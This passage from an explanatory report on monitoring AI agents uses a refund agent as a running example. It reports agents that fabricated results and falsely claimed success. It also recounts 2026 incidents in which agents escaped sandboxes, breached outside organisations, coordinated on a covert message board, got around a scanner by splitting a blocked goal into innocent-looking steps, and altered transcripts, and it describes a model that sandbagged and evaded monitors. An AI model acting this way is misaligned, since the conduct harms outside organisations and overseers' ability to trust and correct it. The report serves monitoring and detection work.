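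The type of task seriously confounds this comparison, because every coding failure in the test was injected, while most natural failures came from general tasks such as web research. When Xu and Gao looked only at the 68 general tasks, the word classifier's drop shrank from 45.7 to 12.5 points, and the confidence interval included zero. They then examined 468 failures, all from general tasks. Among the injected ones, a classifier given the words of each turn detected 64.2 per cent, and one given only features such as the turn's position and length detected 44.6 per cent. Among the natural ones, the words gave no advantage, as the first classifier detected 58.1 per cent and the second 63.1 per cent. This supports the idea that injected errors have recognisable wording even when the type of task is the same, but not a drop as large as the one in the table.

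The figures also measure how often a detector named the exact turn, so a monitor that only had to flag the run might show a smaller drop. Dubey similarly found that a monitor that worked on injected faults ranked natural failures no better than chance, but that result is based on only 11 failures.

The argument is strongest for fixed checks. A check that recomputes the refund from the price and the discount tests only the amount. A payment of €48.00 is wrong by €4.80 whether the model miscalculated or an engineer overwrote the request, so the third premise holds almost by definition. If the order data and the rule are correct, the operator can plant a few wrong refunds and be confident that the check will catch natural ones of the same kind.

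She still does not learn what share of all natural failures the check would catch. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of agents that extract values from the datasheets of electronic parts, reports the same limit. The researchers planted 50 silent failures by withholding tools the agent was supposed to use, and their detector found all 50. But the detector's rules check for the use of those same tools, so the researchers describe the perfect score as "by construction" and say it applies only to faults of that kind. The same would be true of a perfect score on planted €48.00 refunds.

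CatchBench, the benchmark that edited real agent traces, sets out conditions that an injected fault should meet before a score based on it is trusted. The fault must match a documented type of agent failure, no simple detector may be able to find the edit itself, and the altered runs must resemble clean ones overall. The label must not depend on the detector, and people inspecting a sample must agree that the altered step is a real fault. These conditions would have ruled out the ALFAgent runs. But they compare injected faults with clean runs and descriptions of failures, not with natural faults. That would need many labelled examples of natural faults, and Zhao and colleagues injected faults because such examples do not exist at scale.

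### What an imperfect fault can still test

A planted refund can still be useful if it is unrealistic. For a monitor to catch a natural, wrongly issued €48.00 refund, the amount has to reach the trace, the trace has to survive sampling and redaction, the check has to run, and the alarm has to reach someone who can act on it. These steps don't depend on why the amount is wrong. If the operator overwrites the amount in a request and nobody receives an alarm, she has found a problem that would also hide a natural mistake.

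Some of these results apply exactly to natural faults too. Suppose the shop's software selects 5 per cent of runs as they start and keeps only their traces. If the operator plants 20 wrong refunds, she should expect to find about one in storage. This selection happens before the model makes any decision, so natural wrong refunds will be lost at the same rate. Overwriting is the best method for this sort of test because it gives her full control. Twenty planted refunds on real orders would cost the shop €96 in overpayments, while refunds to its own test account would cost nothing. If she uses a test account, she should check that the monitoring treats it like any other account. The agent might also behave differently if it recognises a test.

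The reply works less well for monitors that interpret what they read. If a model judge misses a planted refund, the operator cannot conclude that it would miss a natural one, because the planted one may lack clues that a real mistake would leave. GPT-4.1 did slightly better on natural failures than on injected ones, though the difference could easily be due to chance. If the judge catches the planted refund, it may have detected only the contradiction between the request and the model's sum. The operator can test for this by planting the refund again with reasoning that leads to €48.00. If the judge then lets it through, the contradiction explains the first result. If the judge still flags it and cites the discount, the operator has more reason to trust it, at least with this mistake.

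Planting errors also cannot reveal kinds of failure that the operator hasn't thought of. She knows to overwrite the amount because she already knows that discounts are easy to overlook. If the agent has started refunding the wrong item in orders with two similar kettles, a month of planted discount errors will not expose the problem.

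## Why wrong behaviour is hard to detect

An operator can find the mistakes she didn't think to inject only by spotting them in ordinary traffic, where nobody has labelled the faulty runs. This is hard for several reasons, most of which apply even if she keeps the complete trace.

### Six obstacles

When the model requests €48.00, the refund tool receives a valid request and returns a success code, so no error alerts anyone. Tools can also return wrong results to an agent without an error. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent slightly wrong queries to 15 public research APIs, the interfaces that programs use to query databases. Eleven returned a success code with a wrong or incomplete result for at least one query. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count, which was up to 691 times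 too large.

Wrong behaviour is also hard to detect because a language model that has made a mistake still writes fluent text, whereas a program that crashes prints an error or nothing. "I have refunded the €48.00 you paid" sounds just as trustworthy when the amount is wrong. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that claimed success on tasks they had not completed, and found that confident wording misled model judges whatever the actual outcome.

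Many different runs are acceptable. The refund agent may look up an order once or twice, or ask for a photograph of the crack first. If the order lookup is down, it may find the price in the confirmation email. A monitor that flags every unusual run will flag this sensible workaround.

Harm may appear only after the run ends. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave security-related coding tasks to seven agent systems, all using GPT-4o-mini. In 170 of 1,030 runs, the code passed the available tests but contained a confirmed security flaw. In one case, the agent was supposed to stop users from running their own commands on a server. It limited the input length and renamed some variables, but left in the call that executed the user's text. The tests passed because they used only harmless inputs. Any damage would come later, when an attacker sent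 a malicious one. Agents assigned to review the code did not stop these failures, although the count excludes any flaws that were fixed because of a review.

The trace may not contain the fact that shows the agent acted wrongly. Suppose an employee has already refunded a customer for a kettle by telephone and entered the payment in a ledger that the agent doesn't read. The agent then follows every rule it was given and pays the customer a second time. Recording more of the run would not help, because only the ledger shows the first payment. A forged guardrail verdict is hard to detect for the same reason if the trace lacks the facts needed to verify it.

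Part of the record is also the agent's own account of what it did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work and reported "Done." But it had pushed to a branch of the main repository, while the proposed change under review was linked to a branch in the contributor's own copy. The tests and the push were real, so most of the log was consistent with the false report. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Tang and colleagues studied 20,574 coding sessions, and that inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58 per cent of the misalignment episodes they found.

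### Eight weeks of silent failures in one system

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a working system whose records show most of these obstacles. Wu runs a personal assistant that connects language models to WhatsApp and Discord and carries out about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing an evening digest. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system failed while every automated indicator showed it as healthy.

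| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirk of the operating system or platform | 1, plus 6 smaller events | a text-processing tool rejected some characters and stopped the monitoring script for seven days |
| Mistaken design assumption | 4 | a program looked for a file in the wrong places and ran without its filter for five days |
| Error swallowed or stripped of its cause | 5 | the operator saw only "Bad Gateway" when a provider's free quota ran out |
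| Fabrication | 4 | error messages became a report about an invented crisis |
| Missed operational step, or a blind diagnostic tool | 8 | a new job never ran because nobody added it to the schedule |

The incidents went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days. In the longest one, the operating system was denying a backup job access to a disk. The same restriction blocked the tools that collected evidence about the problem, and the software recorded their empty output as normal. A monitor therefore has to distinguish a check that found nothing from one that could not get the data it needed.

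The 13-hour incident began when an agent completed its task and noted this in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The note inadvertently switched the assistant into a special mode, which any text in that file would trigger. In this mode, the model answered every message with an acknowledgement code. Another component removed the code before delivery, so the user received no replies until someone found the cause.

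The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 further checks on its code and configuration, but roughly 70 per cent of the silent failures were found by a person reading the output, who noticed, for example, that a digest looked shallow or that the previous day's analysis had not arrived. Other incidents surfaced when software that had worked in development ran on the production machine, or when the system's self-checks found a problem. Unit tests found almost none, partly because an error caught by a test would not have become a silent incident.

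A better test of the automated checks is whether they could have caught the incidents when they happened. Wu applied this test to the first 15 incidents and found that no existing check would have fully prevented any of them, although two had come with a partial warning. Twelve involved something no check had ever covered. Checks added afterwards would largely prevent 13 of the 15 from recurring. A model that reviewed each day's output also found real errors, including a fabrication, but it once wrongly reported that a message was truncated.

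These figures come from one system on one computer, with an unusually attentive owner. Wu classified the incidents with the help of Claude, which also drafted the paper, and no independent annotator checked the results. The list omits failures that have not yet been detected. The incidents therefore show that such failures occur and how they can stay hidden, but not how common they are elsewhere. Most of the incidents had causes familiar from ordinary software.

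### Fail-plausible and gray failure

Wu calls the fabrication class "fail-plausible", meaning the system turns an internal error into coherent but false output. In the clearest case, a nightly job used a model to extract noteworthy signals from about 290 notes and then to combine them. A malformed character cut one request short, and the server returned an error. The job wrote its diagnostic messages to the same channel as its results, so the error text entered the store of signals. When the model looked for a theme in this material, it wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system delivered the analysis as a routine digest.

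The operational fault reached the reader as a false statement by a model. A monitor reading the final text would have found no error code, because the model had replaced the errors with an explanation of them. The most important repair was a single redirection that sent diagnostic messages to a separate channel.

Fabrication of this kind can happen without a model. In another of the four incidents, the model call failed and an ordinary fallback program assembled leftover headings into something that looked like a weekly review. The program then recorded in a status file that a model had written the review.

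Cloud engineers have long dealt with a related problem. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) defines a gray failure as a state in which at least one user of a system detects a problem that the system's own monitor does not. For example, a server may keep sending regular "heartbeat" messages to show that it is running while the part that handles requests is stuck. In Microsoft's Azure cloud, some customers' virtual machines lost their network connections, but their heartbeats still reached the monitor by another route, so no one responded until a customer complained.

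To find gray failures, Peng Huang and colleagues recommend measuring something close to what users experience, such as the time a test message takes to travel between two servers. This works because users can tell that the service is bad. Wu describes fail-plausible behaviour as an escalation of gray failure, but it often falls outside that definition. If a reader believes the invented crisis, neither the reader nor the monitor detects a problem, and the 2017 scheme classifies that as no failure.

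The €48.00 refund is similar. The customer receives €4.80 too much and has little reason to complain, whereas a customer who received €4.80 too little might well complain. If the shop relied on complaints to find wrong refunds, it would learn mostly about underpayments and could conclude that the agent tended to refund too little.

### When agents report a fault and when they invent a result

When an agent reports that a tool has failed, the operator has something to detect. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tests when agents report such failures. Its test environment, RetryRealistic, has eight tools (including a file system, a database and a command line), nine types of fault and 30 tasks with known answers. Every task has an alternative route that avoids the fault, and a correct answer counts whichever route the agent takes.

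The researchers tested four agents in 2,100 runs with a scheduled fault. They counted a run as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result, and as a fabrication if it stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact. Overall, 45.6 per cent of runs were correct, 37.1 per cent were honest failures and 17.3 per cent were fabrications. The table shows five of the nine faults.

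| Fault | Correct | Honest failure | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result | 39.5% | 22.2% | 38.3% |
| Malformed result | 55.6% | 28.1% | 16.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 78.1% | 15.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 53.4% | 13.2% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 38.6% | 6.1% |

In one run with a partial result, the agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of 32,000 instead of the correct 48,750. The rate of 38.3 per cent probably understates the danger, because the fault changed the data in only 223 of the 324 runs. In the others, the agent never made the targeted call or the tool returned something the injector could not degrade.

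A further experiment kept the tool and the injection point the same and varied only the tool's response. Agents fabricated in 35.2 per cent of runs with partial data, 19.8 per cent with a valid but empty result, and 16.0 per cent with a refusal. This is good evidence that misleading content itself causes many of the fabrications.

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model, because it explained 6.1 per cent of the variance in fabrication and the model explained 3.8 per cent. About nine-tenths of the variance came from other things, such as the task, chance and how each model responds to each fault. Even so, Llama 3.1 8B fabricated in 25.9 per cent of runs and DeepSeek-V4 in only 5.5 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 (62.9 against 67.6 per cent) but fabricated more than three times as often as it did.

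The wording of the task also affects how often agents falsely report success. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) tested how six models reported back after a tool had failed, and found false claims of success in 22.8 per cent of responses. In the first three models tested, the rate was 85.0 per cent when the prompt forced a choice, but close to zero when the prompt was worded neutrally. An overall fabrication rate therefore depends as much on the mix of tests as on the agents.

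Agents usually fabricated without first showing signs of difficulty. When a tool returned partial or malformed data, they repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs, and 27.8 per cent of those 554 runs ended in fabrication. Kaynar and colleagues call this "silent ingestion", because the agent accepts bad data when it first receives it and builds its answer on it. Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in only 7.0 per cent of runs. An operator who monitors the number of retries will therefore find agents that are stuck but miss most of those that have accepted bad data.

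#### What a second model changed

The researchers then added a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to supervise the agents. Once an error had appeared in a run, the supervisor reviewed each step and could send the agent instructions. Before the agent submitted its final answer, ordinary code recomputed totals and checked whether the stated values appeared in the tool results. The supervisor then checked only whether the remaining answers addressed the question.

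With this supervision, correct answers rose from 45.6 to 56.3 per cent and fabrications fell from 17.3 to 10.8 per cent. For partial results, fabrications fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 per cent. In 224 of the 324 runs, the supervisor never acted because it responded only to errors, and a truncated result does not contain one. The check on values was of little use either, because a sum of the rows the agent received is grounded in those rows. Telling the agents never to invent a value reduced fabrication overall but not for partial results, presumably because they had no sign that anything was missing.

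An earlier version of the supervisor asked the model whether the final answer was fabricated, but this version could not verify the answers either. Of its 118 objections, 46 were to wrong answers and 39 to correct ones.

#### Why the judges disagreed

Kaynar and colleagues first had two model judges label 216 runs by behaviour, such as retry loop, drift from the goal or fabrication. The judges agreed on only 67 per cent of the runs. When they instead compared each final answer with the known correct one and labelled it as correct, fabricated or an honest failure, they agreed on 94 per cent of the same runs.

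Agreement is easier with three options than with many, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.58 for behaviour and 0.91 for answers, so the number of options does not explain the difference by itself. A more likely reason is that one run can loop, drift and then end in fabrication, so the judges must decide which label fits best. They need much less interpretation to decide whether 32,000 matches 48,750.

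When an operator knows the correct amount, comparing the agent's amount with it is probably more reliable than asking a judge model to describe the agent's behaviour. High agreement between judges would not by itself show that they were right, because two models can make the same mistake.

### Hardware also fails silently

Processors, like language models, can fail silently. *Cores that don't count* (2021), by Hochschild and colleagues at Google, describes processor cores that passed their manufacturing tests but sometimes miscalculate, with a wrong result as the only symptom. *Orthrus* (2025), by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, cites tests of more than a million processors at Alibaba, in which 3.61 out of every 10,000 had faults that could silently corrupt data. Such a fault can produce a believable but wrong bank balance without any warning.

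The objection is right that wrong behaviour can be silent, and most of Wu's incidents support this. But engineers can expose many processor errors by repeating the computation, a method that is much weaker against a model's mistakes. Orthrus repeats selected operations on a different core and compares the results. In tests with injected errors, it detected 87 per cent of data corruptions with one core reserved for checking and 96 per cent with four, while slowing the applications by about 4 per cent.

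This works because a correct processor gives exactly one result for a given operation, input and memory state. Orthrus preserves the original input and memory state for the second execution, and it replays recorded values for anything that would naturally vary, such as the time or a random number, so any difference is evidence of an error. The second core is also unlikely to have the same defect. At Alibaba's defect rate, two independently chosen processors would both be defective in about one pair in 7.7 million. Orthrus misses an error if both processors make the same one, or if it did not select the operation for checking.

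### Running the agent again

A second run of the refund agent uses the same model, so whatever caused the first mistake may still be present. Let qᵢ be the probability that the model overlooks the discount on order i. If two runs on that order are otherwise independent, both overlook it with probability qᵢ². Averaged over all orders,

P(both wrong) = (mean of qᵢ)² + variance of qᵢ.

Suppose the model processes each order twice and, in each run, overlooks the discount on 10 per cent of orders on average. If every order carries the same 10 per cent risk, both runs are wrong on only 1 per cent of orders, so the second run exposes 90 per cent of the mistakes in the first. But if the model always overlooks discounts in one format, and that format appears on 10 per cent of orders, both runs are wrong on all of those orders and comparing them exposes none of the mistakes.

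A model often repeats its errors when it answers the same question again. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated unfamiliar quantities. The errors in two answers by the same model to the same question correlated at about 0.9 in three of four data sets, while the errors of different models correlated at about 0.6. Using a different model for the second run should therefore help, but the two models would still share many mistakes.

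Adding more models to a vote doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. When models answered questions wrongly in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, even though for 98.4 per cent of questions at least one model was right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, so a strong judge may share more of a strong agent's errors than a weak judge would.

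These tests used questions with fixed answers rather than agents that call tools, so they are less direct evidence about deployed agents. A mistake in the answer key can also make several correct models appear to share an error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found confident errors that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared, but its comparison was exploratory and covered only 46 questions.

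Two runs can also differ without either being wrong. If the shop allows either a refund or a new kettle, the agent can offer a refund in one run and a kettle in another without making a mistake. An operator can avoid some false alarms by comparing only the refund amount, but that covers only decisions with a single correct amount.

Repeating a run is most useful for catching occasional mistakes. If the model overlooks the discount on any given order once in a hundred attempts, a second run will expose 99 per cent of those mistakes. For errors that recur every time, asking a different question about the same facts is more useful than repeating the original one.

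Dip and colleagues use such questions to check database counts. Suppose the agent asks how many June orders included a kettle, and the service ignores the word "kettle". It returns 400, the total for June, and will return 400 however often the agent asks. Their tool, SilentGuard, also asks for the number of June orders without a kettle and the number of all June orders. The first two counts must add up to the third:

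N(June and kettle) + N(June and no kettle) = N(June).

If the faulty service ignores both filters, it returns 400 each time, and 400 + 400 does not equal 400. The mismatch proves that something is wrong without revealing the correct count. The check would miss a fault that keeps the sum consistent.

When a check detected the contradiction, warning the agents did little to stop them from using the count. Seven models gave wrong answers in 74.0 per cent of runs with a fault, and in 70.1 per cent after a warning that the count had failed the check. When the software withheld the count instead, wrong answers fell to 1.7 per cent, mostly because the agents then said they could not determine it.

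The fixed check that recomputes a refund from the price and discount relies on a similar relation, but the shop cannot use such a calculation to determine whether the agent should have offered a new kettle instead.

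## Which records exposed agents that exceeded their authority

The refund on order 4471 was for the right amount but on another customer's account, so recomputing the amount would not have exposed it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported much more serious unauthorised actions, including break-ins at other organisations.

| Incident | Record that exposed it | Who noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
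| Breach of Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face's own investigation; at OpenAI, an alert about other activity and then matching credentials | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 5 days to Hugging Face's public notice, 9 until OpenAI found the link |
| Access to an Australian Medicare portal, 18 June | review of old runs | OpenAI | up to 54 days until OpenAI documented it, 84 until it told the government |
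| Anthropic's breaches of three organisations, from April | not established | not established | up to about four months until disclosure on 30 July |
| OpenAI network incident, 20 September | not established | OpenAI | not established; public by 25 September |
| Hack in New South Wales, about the end of September | real-time monitoring of training | OpenAI | government told within 48 hours |

The dates for the third and fourth incidents come from news agencies. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached the three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Press Trust of India reported in September that an agent in an OpenAI training run had contacted an outside chatbot, and that OpenAI had stopped the run. Neither set of dates shows when an alarm first went off.

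These agents were in training or under test, and those that attacked Hugging Face ran without OpenAI's usual production safeguards. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often a deployed agent would do such things. They are more useful for comparing kinds of records, because a deployed agent produces most of the same kinds.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI ran agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that test whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems three days later. The report also lists what OpenAI's staff had seen by then.

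| Date | Record | Response |
|---|---|---|
| about 26 May | an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access | none described |
| 27 June | alert for a port sweep, in which software probes many network ports | responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | alert after a shared service went down | responders found that agents had administrator access and rebuilt the service; testing resumed on 7 July |
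| 16 July | Hugging Face's public notice | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| 19 July | alert for unusual identity-related requests | responders stopped the tests that day and found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. The dates support that reading, since the 27 June alarm came two weeks before the breach. Responders traced the alarm to the right evaluation, and the monitoring was early by Gaikwad's measure of detection latency. But when testing resumed, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or did not grasp its significance. A better signal would not have helped much if the same people had made the same decision about it.

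Agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July set off the alert that led OpenAI to the Hugging Face breach. The report treats the two attacks as separate. The alert came more than eight days after a Hugging Face server first returned confidential data to an agent. It would not have gone off if the agents had stopped after 13 July.

Even then, about five and a half hours passed before responders began to stop the tests. In that time, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from one of OpenAI's stores. OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes when its monitors flag concerning activity. Teams that receive an urgent alert must pause the activity unless they confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On that schedule, the tests would have stopped at about 13:00 UTC on 19 July, before agents read the secrets at 14:43. The rule will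 mostly interrupt harmless activity if most alarms are false and take more than half an hour to resolve.

### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* dates the access to 18 June and reports that the files included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

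OpenAI staff found this incident while reviewing old runs after the Hugging Face breach, and no alarm seems to have led them to it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament in November to reconstruct what followed.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record, by 12 August | up to 54 days |
| Internal record to OpenAI's email of 10 September | at least 29 days |
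| Email to its first reading by Services Australia | almost 36 hours |
| First reading to taking the portal offline | about 4 days |

The usual figure of 84 days counts from 18 June in American time to 10 September in Australian time, so the actual interval was just under 83 days. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the time between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". Better telemetry would have shortened the first stage, but it could have done little about a slow decision to notify or an email to a general mailbox.

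OpenAI could conduct the review only because it still had the records. The review began after the company linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, 32 days after the Medicare breach. If OpenAI had kept the agent's traces for only 30 days, the evidence would already have been deleted. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the review goes back to November 2025.

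Most operators could not review old runs on this scale. OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 dedicated processors to search roughly 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A shop whose agent handles refunds would have far less data to search, but it would also need to know what to look for.

OpenAI had an alert in place for the later incident in New South Wales. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company now monitors models in real time during training, and that unintended contact with the internet triggers an alert. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this monitoring allowed OpenAI to inform the state government within 48 hours. The drop from 84 days to two has at least two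 causes, because OpenAI had also decided to notify affected organisations before it fully understood an incident.

### What each kind of record can show

#### Network and credential logs

A network log records which machine contacted which address and when, and a credential log records which account requested access to what. Neither log depends on what the agent writes about itself, and both can expose actions that the agent's final answer leaves out. Two of OpenAI's alerts, on 27 June and 19 July, came from these logs.

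These records do not show the agent's purpose. A port sweep during a cybersecurity test may be part of the task, which might help explain why staff let the run continue on 27 June. To recognise a sweep as out of bounds, a responder needs to know which addresses the task permits.

A second problem is that shared credentials make it harder to tell which agent acted. Many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential for the service that supplied software packages, so that credential alone could not identify an agent. The refund shop would have the same problem if all its agents shared one account with the payment company. Giving each run its own short-lived credential would let an engineer match a suspicious payment to the trace of the run that made it.

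Agents may also gain access to monitoring systems. The secrets the agents read on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The report does not describe tampering with those sensors, but the exposed credentials are a good reason to store logs where the agent's own permissions give it no access.

#### Action sequences

Some out-of-bounds behaviour can be detected only by looking at several steps together. Suppose the refund shop requires a person to approve any refund above €30. The agent requests €43.20 for the kettle, is refused, and then pays €21.60 twice on the same order. Each payment is within the limit, so a check on single actions passes both. A monitor that checks the refusal and both payments together can detect that the agent paid the refused €43.20 without approval.

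OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the same problem in a model designed to work unattended for long periods. In one case, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to obtain other systems' private solutions. The model then pursued the same goal through steps that could each look acceptable. OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions (the trajectory) for attempts to get around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user.

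In another case, the person running an experiment told the model to post its results only on Slack. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions, which called for a public submission on GitHub, and spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment to make one. The submission was valid and the result was good, so a monitor of task success would not have flagged it. To detect the fault, a monitor needs both the experimenter's instruction and the information that it takes priority over the benchmark's. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it and used the method.

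To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and reviewers judged the missed actions to be low severity. OpenAI gives no detection or false-alarm rates. It says that the first version was deliberately conservative and that engineers have since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions, which suggests that false alarms were a noticeable problem.

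Action records also expose side effects when the agent's answer is correct. One of six incidents that OpenAI published on 16 September, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, began with a question about large lakes. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, the agent worked out the correct answer, then uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source. The user did not know about the upload, and a judge that read only the question and the answer would have had no sign of it. OpenAI discovered the incident on 25 May, 114 days before publishing it.

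#### Messages between agents

OpenAI intended the agents in the July tests to work separately, but they found a way to leave notes for one another in the service that supplied their software packages. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board by 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

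These messages show coordination that no single trace contains. One agent assigned work to others, which passed parts of it on. In a sample of 30 runs, nine agents had received work traceable to this coordinator. An investigator reading only one transcript might see an odd experiment that didn't benefit the agent running it, because the results were for the group.

Recording only the traffic through OpenAI's intended collaboration tool for agents would have missed this message board. A count of new entries in the package service might have exposed it sooner, since agents install packages from such a service and have little reason to write to it. In early July, a cruder operational metric, the service's availability, exposed the compromise by accident. Heavy activity by the agents had made the service unavailable, and the responders who came to restore it found the compromise.

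Reading messages takes much longer than counting them. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and about $400,000 in model credits, and they still had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". They also warn that their data is missing a small part of the relevant activity. Their counts of messages on a given subject are therefore estimates.

#### Reasoning text

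Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This is the record most likely to show whether an agent knew that an action was forbidden. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. A network log could have shown the attack, but not that the agents recognised this.

Reasoning text can leave agents' motives unclear. OpenAI and METR both had access to it, but they interpret the attack differently. OpenAI explains it mainly as an attempt to find solutions to the test online. METR concludes that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked and were less interested in stealing answers. The two aims can coexist in a group of 700 agents.

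OpenAI now monitors reasoning text and actions across far more of its research. It claims that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident, and its report gives no false-alarm rate for the system. The alert would also have helped only if the response had been different from the one on 27 June.

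Reasoning text may be becoming a weaker monitoring signal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, reports that Astra controls its reasoning text better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card, the model's detailed safety document, as finding significantly lower monitorability at most output lengths.

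Most of this evidence comes from tests in which the model was instructed to evade the monitor, so it shows that the model can do so, but not that it tends to. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking reasoning. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI presents this as a sign of better alignment, and it may well be, but the overview does not say what the flags were based on. If the monitor relied partly on reasoning text, a model that reveals less in its reasoning would receive fewer flags even if it behaved the same.

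An operator can still raise an alarm over suspicious reasoning text, but the absence of such text is weak evidence that a run was healthy. If an agent refunds order 4471 without mentioning whose order it is, the record of its order lookup still contains account 93.

#### When the agent tries to change the record

The agents in the July tests looked for ways to alter their transcripts because they wrongly believed the scorer would read them to check how the answers had been obtained. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, METR found places where the command shown was not the command that ran. All the discrepancies it saw were small.

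OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This appears to contradict METR, although the two may be describing different things. A log can preserve exactly what the agent submitted and still mislead a reader about what the computer then did. In either case, the remedy is to compare the transcript with a record made outside the agent's environment, such as a log of the programs the host machine ran. For the refund agent, the payment company's statement is such a record, because the agent cannot edit it.

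#### Reports from affected outsiders

Hugging Face caught the attack, reported it to the police and disclosed it five days before OpenAI named its own models as responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 events without knowing which model was responsible. An outsider's logs can show the harm in detail without identifying whose agent caused it.

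OpenAI could make the connection because the two companies' records overlapped. Among files the agents had stored elsewhere, it found Hugging Face credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced. An OpenAI address also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. Operators can make such matches easier by recording, for every outgoing request, an identifier that the other party will also have, such as a payment reference.

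Most affected organisations may never report anything, and an operator who waits for complaints will hear mainly from victims with good monitoring of their own. OpenAI says it has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. The Medicare portal was an old system for publishing statistics, whereas Hugging Face, a technology company, detected an intrusion on its production systems.

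### Evaluation awareness

Real incidents are rare, so an operator may prefer to stage one. She could show the refund agent an order from another account, have a customer ask for the money, and see whether the agent pays and which signals change. Like the earlier methods of inducing wrong behaviour, this alters more than the agent's decision. The agent may recognise the test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and act differently.

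Suppose the agent recognises a share a of the staged cases. Let r be its rate of out-of-bounds refunds when it does not recognise a test, and s the rate when it does. The test then measures

observed rate = (1 − a)r + as.

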